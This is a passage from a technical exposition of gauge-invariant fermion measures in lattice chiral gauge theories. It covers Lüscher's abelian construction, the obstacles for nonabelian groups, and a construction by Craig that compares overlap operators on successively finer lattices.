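where $U^g$ is the field $U$ after a change of axes $g$. The link change $\eta_\mu(x)$ rotates in the same way, so the number $\mathfrak L_\eta$ does not depend on the axes. For U(1) the matrices commute and the current simply stays the same.

This does not yet make the fermion integral gauge-invariant. For that, take a link change that is itself an infinitesimal change of axes, $g(x)=1+\omega(x)$. Then $\eta_\mu(x)=\omega(x)-U(x,\mu)\,\omega(x+\hat\mu)\,U(x,\mu)^{-1}$, and the formula for $\delta_\eta\log Z_F$ becomes

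$$\delta\log Z_F=i\sum_{x,a}\omega^a(x)\Big\{\mathcal A^a(x)-\sum_\mu(\nabla^*_\mu j_\mu)^a(x)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the lattice gauge anomaly,

$$\mathcal A^a(x)=\frac i2\operatorname{tr}\{\gamma_5R(T^a)D(x,x)\}.$$

$D(x,x)$ is the part of the overlap operator that couples a site to itself, $R(T^a)$ is the generator as it acts on the fermions, and the trace runs over spin and charge components. The operator $\nabla^*_\mu$ subtracts the current on the link that enters $x$ from the current on the link that leaves it, after carrying both to the same axes:

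$$(\nabla^*_\mu j_\mu)(x)=j_\mu(x)-V^{-1}\,j_\mu(y)\,V,\qquad y=x-\hat\mu,\quad V=U(y,\mu).$$

The integral is therefore gauge-invariant exactly when

$$\sum_\mu(\nabla^*_\mu j_\mu)^a(x)=\mathcal A^a(x)$$

at every site. This is the divergence equation. For U(1) it means that the net current flowing out of a site equals the anomaly at that site. The anomaly $\mathcal A$ generally isn't zero at nonzero spacing, even for a set of fermions whose anomalies cancel in the continuum, and the measure has to make up the difference.

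Lüscher also requires the current to transform like an axial vector under the rotations and reflections of the lattice. He can arrange this by averaging over these symmetries.

### Integrability

Suppose one has a current with these properties and has fixed the measure at one gauge field $U_0$. To reach another field, follow a path of admissible fields. At each small step, project the basis onto the new allowed subspace, as in the two-state example. At the end, multiply the measure by the inverse of the phase that the current gives for the path, $\exp(i\int\mathfrak L)$. Two paths to the same field must produce the same measure. Going out along one and back along the other makes a closed loop $\gamma$, so the requirement is

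$$W[\gamma]=\mathcal T[\gamma]\quad\text{for every closed loop }\gamma,\qquad W[\gamma]=\exp\Big\{i\oint_\gamma\mathfrak L\Big\}.$$

$\mathcal T[\gamma]$ is the determinant of the rotation with which the transported basis comes back. If $P_0,P_1,\dots,P_n$ are the projectors $\hat P_-$ at successive points of the loop, with $P_n=P_0$, then

$$\mathcal T[\gamma]=\lim_{n\to\infty}\det\{1-P_0+P_nP_{n-1}\cdots P_1P_0\}.$$

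The term $1-P_0$ is there only so that the states outside the allowed subspace contribute a factor of one.

The two-state example satisfies this. Its positive eigenvector is $v=(\cos\frac\theta2,\,e^{i\beta}\sin\frac\theta2)$. With $\varphi_v=0$, the measure term for a change of $\beta$ is $i(v,\partial_\beta v)=-\sin^2(\theta/2)$. Integrating over a full turn gives $W=e^{-2\pi i\sin^2(\theta/2)}$, the factor found earlier for the transported state. A smooth phase $\varphi_v$ that returns to its starting value, up to a multiple of $2\pi$, would not change $W$.

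Lüscher proved the converse, that any smooth current satisfying $W=\mathcal T$ for all closed loops comes from a smooth measure. This measure is unique up to one constant phase in each connected component of the space of admissible fields. One can therefore look for such a current instead of choosing bases directly.

For a very small loop, made of a step $\eta$, a step $\zeta$ and the way back, the condition takes a local form:

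$$\mathfrak L_{[\eta,\zeta]}+\delta_\eta\mathfrak L_\zeta-\delta_\zeta\mathfrak L_\eta=-2\operatorname{Im}\operatorname{Tr}\{\hat P_-\,(\delta_\eta\hat P_-)\,(\delta_\zeta\hat P_-)\}.$$

Each side is a curvature, meaning a phase per unit of area in the space of gauge fields. The right side contains only the projector, so one can compute it without knowing the measure. The term $\mathfrak L_{[\eta,\zeta]}$ appears because the result of successive nonabelian link changes depends on their order. In the two-state example, both sides equal $-\frac12\sin\theta$ for steps in $\theta$ and $\beta$.

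If a loop can shrink to a point, it is the edge of a surface of admissible fields. When we divide that surface into tiny squares, the phases along their shared edges cancel, and the local condition for the squares gives $W=\mathcal T$ for the loop. Other loops enclose a hole, and for them the local condition is not enough. In the two-state example, we can remove both poles from the sphere and add a constant $c$ to the measure term for $\beta$. This leaves the curvature unchanged everywhere but multiplies $W$ around the equator by $e^{2\pi ic}$, so $W$ is wrong unless $c$ is an integer.

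If the poles are included, a different obstacle arises because no current can be smooth over the whole sphere. Such a current would make the total curvature zero, but the curvature $-\frac12\sin\theta$ integrates to $-2\pi$. The discontinuity in the phase of $v$ is the same problem. The total curvature over any closed surface is a multiple of $2\pi$, a fact that Lüscher uses.

### The abelian solution on an infinite lattice

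For U(1), Lüscher considers left-handed fermions with integer charges $e_1,\dots,e_N$. A link $U$ multiplies the fermion with charge $e$ by $U^e$. A plaquette is a phase $e^{iF_{\mu\nu}}$, and a field is admissible if every angle $F_{\mu\nu}$ is smaller in size than a fixed $\varepsilon$. He starts on an infinite lattice, where every admissible field has a potential $A_\mu(x)$ such that

$$U(x,\mu)=e^{iA_\mu(x)},\qquad F_{\mu\nu}(x)=\partial_\mu A_\nu(x)-\partial_\nu A_\mu(x),$$

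with $\partial_\mu$ the difference between neighboring sites.

He then determines what the anomaly can look like. It is gauge-invariant and local, and the Ginsparg–Wilson relation implies that its sum over all sites does not change when one deforms the gauge field in a finite region. Lüscher had proved in an earlier paper that any quantity with these properties has the form

$$\mathcal A(x)=\partial^*_\mu k_\mu(x)+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mu\nu\rho\sigma}\,F_{\rho\sigma}(y)\,F_{\mu\nu}(x),\qquad y=x+\hat\mu+\hat\nu,$$

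with sums over repeated indices. Here $\gamma$ is a constant, $\epsilon_{\mu\nu\rho\sigma}$ is the antisymmetric symbol, $\partial^*_\mu$ is the backward difference and $k_\mu$ is a gauge-invariant local current. The term with $\gamma$ is a lattice version of the product $\mathbf E\cdot\mathbf B$ of the electric and magnetic fields. This formula is exact at nonzero spacing.

A fermion of charge $e$ contributes to $\gamma$ in proportion to $e^3$, because each factor of $F$ brings one power of the charge and the generator in the definition of $\mathcal A$ brings a third. If

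$$\sum_\alpha e_\alpha^3=0,$$

only the divergence of $k$ remains, and a local measure current can match it. If the sum is not zero, no local gauge-invariant current can, so the construction fails for anomalous theories, as it should. Lüscher's example of a good set is eight fermions of charge 1 and one of charge $-2$. The hypercharges of one Standard Model generation also satisfy the condition, as the table of their cubes showed.

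One could now try $j=k$. That solves the divergence equation but in general gives the wrong phases around small loops. To get these right, Lüscher shrinks the potential. The fields

$$U_t(x,\mu)=e^{itA_\mu(x)},\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

form a path from the trivial field to $U$, and the plaquette angles along it are $tF_{\mu\nu}$. They never exceed their final size, so the whole path is admissible. A small change $\eta$ of the final field gives a neighboring path, and the two paths enclose a narrow strip. Lüscher adds up the projector curvature over the strip and includes a correction:

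$$\mathfrak L^\star_\eta=-2\int_0^1dt\,\operatorname{Im}\operatorname{Tr}\{\hat P_-\,(\partial_t\hat P_-)\,(\delta_\eta\hat P_-)\}+\int_0^1dt\sum_x\{\eta_\mu k_\mu+A_\mu\,\delta_\eta k_\mu\}.$$

(In this formula $\eta$ is a real number on each link, $\hat P_-$ and $k$ are evaluated along the path $U_t$, and $k$ has been averaged over the lattice symmetries.)

The integral over the strip ensures that the local integrability condition holds. Shrinking the potential connects each point of a small square in the space of gauge fields to the trivial field. Together with the square, the strips above its four edges form a closed pyramid with the trivial field at its tip. The total projector curvature over such a pyramid is zero, so the four strips together give the curvature of the square.

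But the result still depends on the choice of potential, since gauge transformations change $A$ without any physical effect. The correction removes this dependence. It is the variation of $\sum A_\mu k_\mu$, so it adds no curvature and does not change the loop phases. It also gives the current the right divergence. For a gauge transformation $\omega(x)$, the strip contributes $\omega(x)\int t\,\partial_t\mathcal A_t(x)\,dt$ at each site and the correction contributes $\omega(x)\int\mathcal A_t(x)\,dt$, where $\mathcal A_t$ is the anomaly for the field $U_t$. The integrands sum to the derivative of $t\mathcal A_t$, so the two contributions add up to $\omega(x)\mathcal A_1(x)$, where $\mathcal A_1$ is the anomaly of the actual field. The current is also local, even though a potential is not a local function of the links.

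### Magnetic flux on a finite lattice

A computer, and Craig's theorem, need a finite lattice with periodic boundaries. On a lattice of $L$ sites in each direction, the plaquette angles in any plane of an admissible field add up to a multiple of $2\pi$:

$$\sum_{\text{plane}}F_{\mu\nu}=2\pi m_{\mu\nu}.$$

The integers $m_{\mu\nu}$ count the magnetic flux through the planes. Since integers cannot change continuously, no path of admissible fields connects a field with flux to the trivial field, and the space of admissible fields splits into separate sectors.

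The bound on the plaquettes limits the flux to $|m_{\mu\nu}|<\varepsilon L^2/2\pi$. For Standard Model hypercharges multiplied by six, the largest charge is 6, and the known bound for the overlap operator then requires $\varepsilon<1/180$. Even a single unit of flux therefore requires a lattice with at least 34 sites in each direction. The flux sectors still matter, because the continuum limit requires ever larger lattices.

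In each sector Lüscher picks a reference field with constant field strength. Every other field in the sector is this reference field multiplied by a field of zero field strength and by $e^{iA^T_\mu(x)}$, where $A^T$ is a periodic potential. He shrinks only $A^T$. Two kinds of loops then remain that cannot shrink to a point:

- One can rotate the axes at a single site by a phase that runs from 0 to $2\pi$. The divergence equation gives $W=e^{2\pi i\mathcal A(y)}$ for a rotation at the site $y$, and a direct calculation of $\mathcal T$ gives the same phase.
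- One can multiply all the links that cross a given plane of the lattice by $e^{it}$, with $t$ from 0 to $2\pi$. This leaves every plaquette unchanged. A reflection of the lattice through a point turns the loop into itself run backwards, and this determines $\mathcal T$ up to a sign.

To fix the sign in sectors with flux, Lüscher also requires the number of fermions with charge $e$ or $-e$ to be even for every odd $e$. He did not know whether this was a real limitation or a technical one. The hypercharges of a Standard Model generation satisfy it, with six components of charge 1 and two of charge $-3$. Without flux, the sign depends only on the total number of odd charges, which is even whenever the cubes of the charges add up to zero.

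The current from the infinite lattice also misses the effects of fermions that travel all the way around the periodic lattice. The error falls off roughly as $e^{-L/\varrho}$, where $\varrho$ is the range of the overlap operator in lattice units. The missing curvature has a total of $2\pi n$ over any closed surface, where $n$ is a whole number. On a large lattice this total is also tiny, so $n$ must be zero, and a small correction to the current can then supply the missing curvature. Any error in the divergence equation, summed over the lattice, would also have to be a whole number, so it too vanishes on a large lattice.

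This gives a smooth, local and gauge-invariant measure for abelian chiral theories on all sufficiently large lattices. The relative weight and phase of each flux sector remain free. Lüscher regarded the result as answering a question of principle, since the current on a finite lattice is too complicated for practical simulations.

### Why the same path fails for nonabelian fields

The nonabelian field strength contains a product of potentials in addition to the derivative, $F=dA+A\wedge A$. If one scales the potential to $tA$, the field strength becomes

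$$F_t=t\,dA+t^2A\wedge A.$$

The two terms scale differently. Take a field with $F=0$, so that $dA=-A\wedge A$. On the way to zero its field strength is

$$F_t=(t^2-t)\,A\wedge A,$$

which at $t=\frac12$ equals $-\frac14A\wedge A$. Admissibility limits $F$ but not $A$, so this can be as large as one likes.

A single SU(2) plaquette is enough to see it. Give its four links, in order around the square, the values

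$$e^{i\pi\sigma_1/2},\quad e^{i\pi\sigma_2/2},\quad e^{i\pi\sigma_3/2},\quad 1,$$

where the $\sigma$'s are the Pauli matrices. Their product is $(i\sigma_1)(i\sigma_2)(i\sigma_3)=1$, so there is no field at all, only twisted color axes. Now halve the potential. The links become $e^{i\pi\sigma_1/4}$, $e^{i\pi\sigma_2/4}$, $e^{i\pi\sigma_3/4}$ and 1, and their product is $e^{i\pi\sigma_2/4}$. Its distance from the identity is $2\sin(\pi/8)\approx0.77$, more than twenty times the bound of $1/30$. For U(1), the angles of the four links would add up to zero before and after halving.

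The definition of the measure needs a rule that works smoothly and locally for every admissible field, so untwisting the axes before shrinking this particular field would not be enough. Outside the admissible fields the projector can jump, and its curvature is then undefined. Craig avoids the problem by comparing the projector with projectors on finer lattices instead of shrinking the potential.

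The other parts of the abelian proof do not carry over either. The cubic condition has a nonabelian form,

$$\operatorname{tr}\,R(X)^3=0\quad\text{for every real combination }X\text{ of the generators},$$

but nobody had an exact classification of the lattice anomaly for nonabelian groups. Lüscher turned the search for a current into a problem in six dimensions. He let the gauge field depend on two additional continuous coordinates and constructed from the projector a quantity $q$ on the enlarged space whose total does not change under local deformations. If $q$ is the divergence of a gauge-invariant local current, then a current $j$ exists that satisfies both the divergence equation and the local integrability condition. He could show this to every order in the lattice spacing, and he wrote that the full classification "does not seem to be an impossible task". According to Craig, the nonperturbative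 result is still missing. Even with it, one would have to check the loops that cannot shrink, and the space of nonabelian admissible fields is more complicated than the torus that Lüscher found for U(1).

### Results for particular nonabelian cases

In *Lattice regularization of chiral gauge theories to all orders of perturbation theory* (2000), Lüscher solved the problem for any compact gauge group and any anomaly-free set of fermions, to all orders in an expansion in the coupling $g_0$. He credits Hiroshi Suzuki with the first solution of this kind and gives a simpler proof. Writing the links as $U=e^{g_0A}$, in lattice units, turns the projector curvature into a power series in $g_0$. The condition $\operatorname{tr}R(X)^3=0$ removes all its terms up to order $g_0^2$. In the first term that can be nonzero, the components of the potential behave like separate abelian fields, so the abelian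 classification applies and gives the leading part of the measure term. Lüscher then extends this part to a fully gauge-invariant expression, subtracts it and repeats the argument at the next order.

The measure term starts at order $g_0^4$ and affects only interactions of five or more gauge bosons, so it can often be left out of calculations with few particles. But the expansion describes only fields close to the trivial one, up to a change of axes. It therefore does not establish a current for all admissible fields and cannot be used to detect global anomalies.

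For real representations there is an exact solution without any expansion. A representation is real if all its matrices can be written with real entries, as is the case for the gluons' representation. In *Real Representation in Chiral Gauge Theories on the Lattice*, Suzuki pairs each allowed state $v$ with a partner made from its complex conjugate, which is also an allowed state. If $v$ turns by a phase, its partner turns by the opposite phase, so the measure term is zero. The anomaly also vanishes, and any two bases made of such pairs give the same measure. The construction works for every admissible field, although the relative weights of the topological sectors remain open. It does not work for the Standard Model, because the partner of a left-handed quark would need charges that no left-handed particle in the theory has.

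The SU(2) doublet is nearly real, since its complex conjugate is the same representation in a different basis. Its local anomaly also vanishes, but Suzuki cites a proof that the doublet has no globally consistent measure, which is the lattice form of Witten's global anomaly.

A Standard Model generation escapes this anomaly because it has an even number of doublets. Kadoh and Kikukawa (2007) used this in *A construction of the Glashow-Weinberg-Salam model on the lattice* to treat the electroweak group SU(2) × U(1). If the hypercharge field has no magnetic flux, one can deform it continuously to the trivial field without changing the SU(2) field. At the end of this path the four doublets are identical, and no other fermion couples to the gauge field. Besides the condition on the cubic sum, the construction requires the doublets' hypercharges to sum to zero, which they do: $1+1+1-3=0$. It covers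 every topological sector of the SU(2) field.

Kadoh and Kikukawa expected this to be enough to describe processes that change the number of baryons (particles like the proton), because in four continuous dimensions an abelian field has no winding number of its own. But their proof leaves out fields with hypercharge flux and includes no links for the strong force.

Kikukawa (2017), in *On the gauge invariant path-integral measure for the overlap Weyl fermions*, used a different method for SO(10), strictly Spin(10). This larger group has a sixteen-dimensional representation that contains one Standard Model generation and a right-handed neutrino. Kikukawa integrates over both the left- and right-handed components of the fermion field, so the measure is as simple as in QCD. To remove the right-handed half, he inserts gauge-invariant products of right-handed fields, called 't Hooft vertices,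 which use up all the right-handed integration variables. The measure is gauge-invariant in every topological sector.

He could not show that it depends locally on the gauge field. He proposed testing this with Monte Carlo simulations, at least in a weak-coupling expansion, where the fermions' complex phases cause no problems. Craig also lists smoothness for general admissible fields as an open question.

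## How the construction compares fermions on successively finer lattices

Craig refines the lattice while keeping the gauge field fixed, whereas Lüscher's abelian method shrinks the field on a fixed lattice. Smaller squares bring the plaquettes closer to the identity, just as a weaker field does. Because the field stays the same, refining the lattice also does not change the relative size of $dA$ and $A\wedge A$.

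This gives an indirect way to find the phase that the measure needs. For a closed loop of gauge fields, let $\mathcal T_0$ be the phase that the fermion states acquire when transported around it on the original lattice, $\mathcal T_1$ the phase for the same loop on a lattice with a third of the spacing, $\mathcal T_2$ the phase for a ninth, and so on. If these phases approach one, $\mathcal T_0$ is the product of the ratios $\mathcal T_0/\mathcal T_1$, $\mathcal T_1/\mathcal T_2$, and so on. Craig computes each ratio from a formula that involves only two neighboring lattices, and the sum of these formulas is the measure term. Witten describes the method as using the behavior near a continuum limit to define a measure on the lattice.

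The finer lattices are only auxiliary. The fermions in the path integral stay on the original sites, their action contains the original overlap operator $D[U]$, and the gauge field still consists of one matrix per original link. The links and the physical lattice spacing stay fixed during the refinement, so this is not the continuum limit of the interacting theory. In the 1990s, Hernández and Sundrum also interpolated gauge fields to finer lattices, but they put the theory's fermions on those lattices.

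Craig first treats the group SU(5) with left-handed fermions in the 10 plus 5-bar, whose fifteen components make up one Standard Model generation. The original lattice spacing is one.

### A smooth connection from the links

The links carry color vectors between neighboring sites. A finer lattice also has sites in between, which have no color axes yet. Craig therefore constructs a connection on continuous spacetime. It consists of a five-dimensional color space at every point $y$ and a rule for carrying color vectors along any path.

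The construction uses the original sites near $y$, at most four in each direction, or 256 in all. Each site $i$ has a smooth weight $\phi_i(y)$, which is zero if the site is 13/8 or more away from $y$ in any direction. The squares of the weights add up to one. To compare colors at two of these sites, Craig multiplies the links along paths that complete all steps in one direction before starting the next. He averages the products over the 24 possible orders of the four directions, then adjusts the average to get an SU(5) matrix, $u_{ij}$. For an admissible field, the products along any two of these paths differ by at most $54\varepsilon$, so the choice of path matters little.

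A color vector at $y$ ought to look like a list of vectors, one at each nearby site, that agree when one carries them from site to site. One can find such lists with the matrix

$$K_{ij}=\phi_i\,u_{ij}\,\phi_j.$$

If every plaquette is the identity, the lists with entries $\phi_i u_{ik}v$, where $v$ is a color vector at some fixed site $k$, are perfectly consistent. $K$ leaves them unchanged and sends every list orthogonal to them to zero. They form a five-dimensional space because $v$ has five components. For other admissible fields, going from $j$ to $i$ directly gives a slightly different result from going through $k$, so no list is perfectly consistent. But $K$ still has five eigenvalues near one, and the rest are near zero. The eigenvectors for the five eigenvalues near one span the color space at $y$.

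To carry a color vector a short distance, one projects it onto the color space at the next point. The same rule transports the fermion states, except that the gauge field changes instead of the position in spacetime. A small correction to the overall phase ensures that the transport matrices have determinant one.

At each point, the resulting connection depends only on links in a fixed neighborhood, and its field strength is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. Changing the color axes at the original sites changes the connection only by the corresponding rotation. The reconstruction also doesn't require choosing axes for the whole lattice. In the SU(2) example, where halving the potential produced a strong field, the reconstruction gives a connection with zero field strength. If all plaquettes on the lattice are the identity, the connection's transport along the original edges reproduces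 the links exactly.

Witten notes that several earlier papers had shown, in varying generality, that admissible lattice fields can be interpolated to continuum fields. Such a field therefore has a definite instanton number, which can be taken to be that of its interpolation. Liu (2026), in *Matching lattice and continuum chiral determinants at finite volume*, examined Craig's interpolation on links that come from a known smooth potential. To first order in the potential, the interpolation recovers any potential that is a constant plus a linear function of position. It also creates ripples with wavelengths near the lattice spacing, and Liu proved bounds on them.

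### Links on the finer lattices

The finer lattices have spacings $h_n=3^{-n}$. Each original site has $3^4=81$ children, Craig's term for the closest sites of the next lattice, including one at the original site's own position. With three fine sites per coarse spacing, every fine site has a unique nearest parent. Halving the spacing instead would put some fine sites midway between two parents.

A child inherits its color axes from its parent, by transport along the straight line between them. The link on a fine edge is the connection's transport along that edge, written in these axes. For neighboring sites $y$ and $y'$ on the lattice with spacing $h$, the link that carries colors from $y'$ to $y$ is

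$$f_h(y)^\dagger\,\tau_{yy'}\,f_h(y').$$

The five columns of $f_h(y)$ are the color axes at $y$, and the transports $\tau_{yy'}$ are the links of the gauge field $F_hU$. After many refinements, a site inherits its axes through a long chain of ancestors, but each step in the chain is a third as long as the one before. In each direction the steps add up to less than $\frac13+\frac19+\frac1{27}+\dots=\frac12$, so the axes always come from a nearby original site. The response of the fine links to a change in the original links therefore stays bounded, however fine the lattice.

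The fine links themselves need not be close to the identity. For example, divide the edge from site 0 to site 1 into three parts. The fine site at 1/3 inherits its axes from 0, so the link between these two sites is the identity. The one between 2/3 and 1 is the identity too, because 2/3 inherits its axes from 1. The middle link therefore contains the entire rotation along the original edge. Plaquettes do become small, since the axes cancel around a closed square:

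$$\lVert 1-(F_hU)(p)\rVert\le C\varepsilon h^2,$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the field, the spacing or the size of the lattice.

At spacing one, the connection gives back the original links only approximately, with an error of at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ on each link. A measure built for those approximate links would belong to a slightly different set of allowed fermion states. Craig therefore starts the sequence with the actual links:

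$$U^{(0)}=U,\qquad U^{(n)}=F_{h_n}U\quad(n\ge1).$$

For an original lattice with eight sites in each direction, the sequence begins as follows.

| Level $n$ | Spacing | Sites per direction | Sites | Bound on $\lVert1-U(p)\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 4,096 | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | 1/3 | 24 | 331,776 | $C\varepsilon/9$ |
| 2 | 1/9 | 72 | 26,873,856 | $C\varepsilon/81$ |
| 3 | 1/27 | 216 | 2,176,782,336 | $C\varepsilon/729$ |

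### Putting both operators on the same space

To compare the allowed states on two lattices, one needs operators that act on the same space. In the example, fermion fields have 245,760 components on the original lattice and 19,906,560 on the next. Craig places the coarse fields inside the fine space by copying the spinor at each coarse site to its 81 children:

$$(I\psi)(3x+k)=\tfrac19\,\psi(x),\qquad k\in\{-1,0,1\}^4.$$

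Here $x$ labels a coarse site and $3x+k$ its children. Each copy has $1/81$ of the original squared length, so the total is unchanged:

$$\sum_{x,k}|(I\psi)(3x+k)|^2=\sum_x 81\cdot\tfrac1{81}\,|\psi(x)|^2=\sum_x|\psi(x)|^2.$$

Each child inherits its parent's spinor and color axes together, so the spinor's components stay the same and the copying involves no color rotations that depend on the gauge field. The matrix $I$ is therefore constant. The comparison still depends on the links through $F_hU$, where all the inherited axes appear.

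The other 19,660,800 dimensions of the fine space contain fields whose 81 values add up to zero around every coarse site. The coarse Wilson operator says nothing about these added states, so Craig lets $\gamma_5$ act on them. The extended coarse operator is

$$I\,H(U^{(n)})\,I^\dagger+\gamma_5\,(1-II^\dagger),$$

where $II^\dagger$ projects onto the copied coarse fields.

The allowed fermion states are those with a positive eigenvalue. Half of the added states are allowed, namely those with $\gamma_5=+1$. The antifermion projector $P_+$ also selects the states with $\gamma_5=+1$, so the extension adds the same states to the fermions and the antifermions.

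Multiplying an added basis vector by $e^{i\alpha}$ leaves the measure $dc\,d\bar c$ unchanged, because its fermion factor $dc$ acquires $e^{i\alpha}$ and its antifermion factor $d\bar c$ acquires $e^{-i\alpha}$. The added states also do not change with the links, so they contribute no phase around a loop. The loop phase of the extended coarse operator is therefore that of the coarse lattice alone. This holds even if the numbers of allowed fermion and antifermion states differ, as they can when instantons are present.

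### Interpolating the operators instead of the gauge field

With both operators on one space, Craig joins them by a straight line:

$$H_{n,s}=(1-s)\,H(U^{(n+1)})+s\left\{I\,H(U^{(n)})\,I^\dagger+\gamma_5(1-II^\dagger)\right\},\qquad0\le s\le1.$$

At $s=0$ this is the fine operator, and at $s=1$ it is the extended coarse one.

The intermediate operators do not come from any gauge field. A Wilson operator connects each site only to its nearest neighbors, but the coarse part of $H_{n,s}$ connects every child of one coarse site to every child of the next. This is not a problem, because defining allowed states and transporting them requires only a Hermitian matrix that varies smoothly and has no zero eigenvalue. Craig therefore needs only a path of matrices with a gap. This is a much weaker requirement than Lüscher's, which is a path of admissible gauge fields.

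The gap still takes work to prove, because two matrices can both have a gap and yet lose it halfway. For example, $\gamma_5$ and $-\gamma_5$ have only the eigenvalues $\pm1$, but their average is zero. Craig proves that for small enough $\varepsilon$ there is a number $g>0$ with

$$H_{n,s}^2\ge g^2$$

for every $s$, every refinement level, every admissible field and every lattice size.

### The gap without a gauge field

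Set all links to the identity first. The Wilson operator at momentum $k$, in units of its own lattice, is then

$$H(k)=\sum_\mu\Gamma_\mu\sin k_\mu+\gamma_5M(k),\qquad M(k)=\sum_\mu(1-\cos k_\mu)-1,$$

where $\Gamma_\mu=i\gamma_5\gamma_\mu$. The five matrices $\Gamma_1,\dots,\Gamma_4,\gamma_5$ anticommute and square to one. Copying a coarse wave of momentum $p$ gives a combination of the 81 fine waves whose momenta satisfy $3k=p$, up to multiples of $2\pi$ in each component.

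At $p=0$ one can do the whole calculation by hand. Each component of $k$ is 0 or $\pm2\pi/3$. The copied coarse wave is constant, so it consists only of the fine wave with $k=0$, where both operators equal $-\gamma_5$. Nothing changes there as $s$ varies. The other 80 waves are added states, and for them the operator moves from $H(k)$ to $\gamma_5$. If just one component of $k$ is nonzero, then $\sin^2k=3/4$ and $M=1/2$, so

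$$H_{n,s}^2=\tfrac34(1-s)^2+\tfrac14(1+s)^2=1-s+s^2.$$

This is smallest at $s=\frac12$, where it equals $3/4$. When more components are nonzero, it is at least one. So at zero momentum, every eigenvalue has magnitude at least $\sqrt3/2\approx0.87$.

At other momenta the copied field mixes the fine waves, but only through its four spin components. Craig uses this to reduce the equation $H_{n,s}\psi=0$ from 324 components (81 waves with four spin components each) to four:

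$$\left[1+s\,(b\cdot\Gamma)(c\cdot\Gamma)\right]\zeta=0.$$

Here $\Gamma$ stands for the five anticommuting matrices, and $\zeta$ is the part of $\psi$ in the copied coarse space. The vector $c$ comes from the coarse operator, and its first four components are $\sin p_\mu$. The vector $b$ comes from the fine waves, weighted by their share in the copied field. Because the matrices anticommute, a nonzero solution exists only if $b$ and $c$ point in opposite directions. Finding one component in which they have the same sign therefore rules out a nonzero solution.

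Take a component with $p_\mu=90^\circ$. The three fine momenta in that direction are $30^\circ$, $-90^\circ$ and $150^\circ$. For fixed momenta in the other directions, their combined contribution to $b_\mu$ is a positive factor times

$$\frac{\cot15^\circ}{\Delta(30^\circ)}-\frac{\cot45^\circ}{\Delta(90^\circ)}+\frac{\cot75^\circ}{\Delta(150^\circ)}\approx\frac{3.73}{\Delta(30^\circ)}-\frac{1}{\Delta(90^\circ)}+\frac{0.27}{\Delta(150^\circ)}.$$

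The function $\Delta$ is positive and does not decrease between $0^\circ$ and $180^\circ$, so the first term outweighs the negative one. This makes $b_\mu$ positive, like $\sin p_\mu$. The same argument works whenever $\sin p_\mu$ is not zero. For the remaining momenta, whose components are all 0 or $\pi$, Craig checks the operator directly.

Thus no eigenvalue is zero at any momentum or any $s$. Since both range over closed, bounded sets, the smallest absolute eigenvalue has a positive minimum $g_*$, whose value the proof does not need.

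### The gap for admissible fields

Carrying the color axes outward from the center of a limited patch brings the links there close to the identity, but no choice of axes does this everywhere for a general admissible field. If the patch extends $L$ coarse sites from its center, the operator there differs from the free operator by at most $C'\varepsilon(L+1)$, where $C'$ is another constant. At the first level, this error also includes the difference between $U$ and its reconstruction.

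To combine the patches, Craig multiplies the fermion field by overlapping tent-shaped windows whose squares add up to one. The free bound applies in each window. But the operator connects neighboring sites, where the window has slightly different heights, and this causes an error of at most $8\sqrt3/L$. For any fermion field $v$, the result is

$$\lVert H_{n,s}v\rVert\ge\left[g_*-C'\varepsilon(L+1)-\frac{8\sqrt3}{L}\right]\lVert v\rVert.$$

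Larger windows reduce the last error but increase the other one, so one first chooses $L$ large enough that $8\sqrt3/L\le g_*/4$, then $\varepsilon$ small enough that $C'\varepsilon(L+1)\le g_*/4$. Together the errors take up at most half of the free gap $g_*$, which leaves $g=g_*/2$. The argument is for an infinite lattice, but it extends to a periodic lattice of any size, even one smaller than a window, because one can lay enough copies of the periodic field side by side to make the effect of the edges negligible.

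The proof gives a very strict bound on the plaquettes. The calculation at zero momentum gives $g_* \le \sqrt3/2$, so $L$ must be at least 64 and $\varepsilon$ must be correspondingly small. Craig does not calculate $\varepsilon$ and lists the best possible bound as a question for further work.

### What one comparison contributes

The gap guarantees that the projector onto the positive eigenvalues,

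$$P_{n,s}=\frac{1+\operatorname{sign}H_{n,s}}2,$$

varies smoothly with $s$ and with the original links. For a small change $\eta$ of those links, Craig defines

$$B_n(\eta)=i\int_0^1\operatorname{Tr}\{P_{n,s}\,[\partial_sP_{n,s},\delta_\eta P_{n,s}]\}\,ds,$$

where the square brackets denote a commutator. This is the strip integral from Lüscher's abelian formula, with the interpolation between two operators in place of the shrinking potential. One side of the strip belongs to the links $U$ and the other to the slightly changed links. The trace runs over the fine lattice, but $\eta$ is a change of the original links, so $B_n$ gives a current on the original lattice. In computing $\delta_\eta P_{n,s}$ one must include every effect of that change: on the connection, on the inherited axes and on the fine links.

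The proposed measure term is the sum of all comparisons:

$$\mathfrak L_\eta=\sum_{n=0}^\infty B_n(\eta).$$

Each term satisfies two exact identities. Let $\Omega_n$ be the projector curvature on lattice $n$, computed for changes of the original links. With $d$ for the curvature that a measure term produces,

$$dB_n=\Omega_n-\Omega_{n+1},\qquad \exp\Big\{i\oint_\gamma B_n\Big\}=\frac{\mathcal T_n}{\mathcal T_{n+1}}.$$

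The first identity follows from considering a box whose bottom is a tiny square in the space of gauge fields and whose height is the interpolation from $s=0$ to $s=1$. The total projector curvature over its surface is zero, as it was for the pyramids in Lüscher's proof, so the curvature through the four sides equals the difference between the curvatures through the top and the bottom. By definition, the sides give the curvature of $B_n$, while the top and bottom give $\Omega_n$ and $\Omega_{n+1}$.

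For the second identity, we replace the square with a closed loop $\gamma$, so the box becomes a cylinder. If we divide its surface into tiny squares, the phases along the inner edges cancel as before, leaving only those along the coarse loop at $s=1$ and the fine loop at $s=0$, traversed backwards. These phases give $\mathcal T_n/\mathcal T_{n+1}$, and the total curvature of the surface is $\oint_\gamma B_n$. The cylinder exists even if $\gamma$ encloses a hole in the space of admissible fields, because the loop itself does not have to be filled.

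The two-state example makes it possible to check the formula. Let the interpolation change $\theta$ from $60^\circ$ to $90^\circ$, and let the loop be a full turn of $\beta$. The curvature is $-\frac12\sin\theta$, so the integral over the cylinder is

$$2\pi\int_{60^\circ}^{90^\circ}\left(-\tfrac12\sin\theta\right)d\theta=-\frac\pi2,$$

which gives a phase of $e^{-i\pi/2}=-i$. The loop phases found earlier were $-i$ at $60^\circ$ and $-1$ at $90^\circ$, and their ratio $(-1)/(-i)$ is also $-i$.

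### Three refinements

Consider the four lattices in the table, with spacings 1, 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27. There are three comparisons between them, and for any closed loop of gauge fields,

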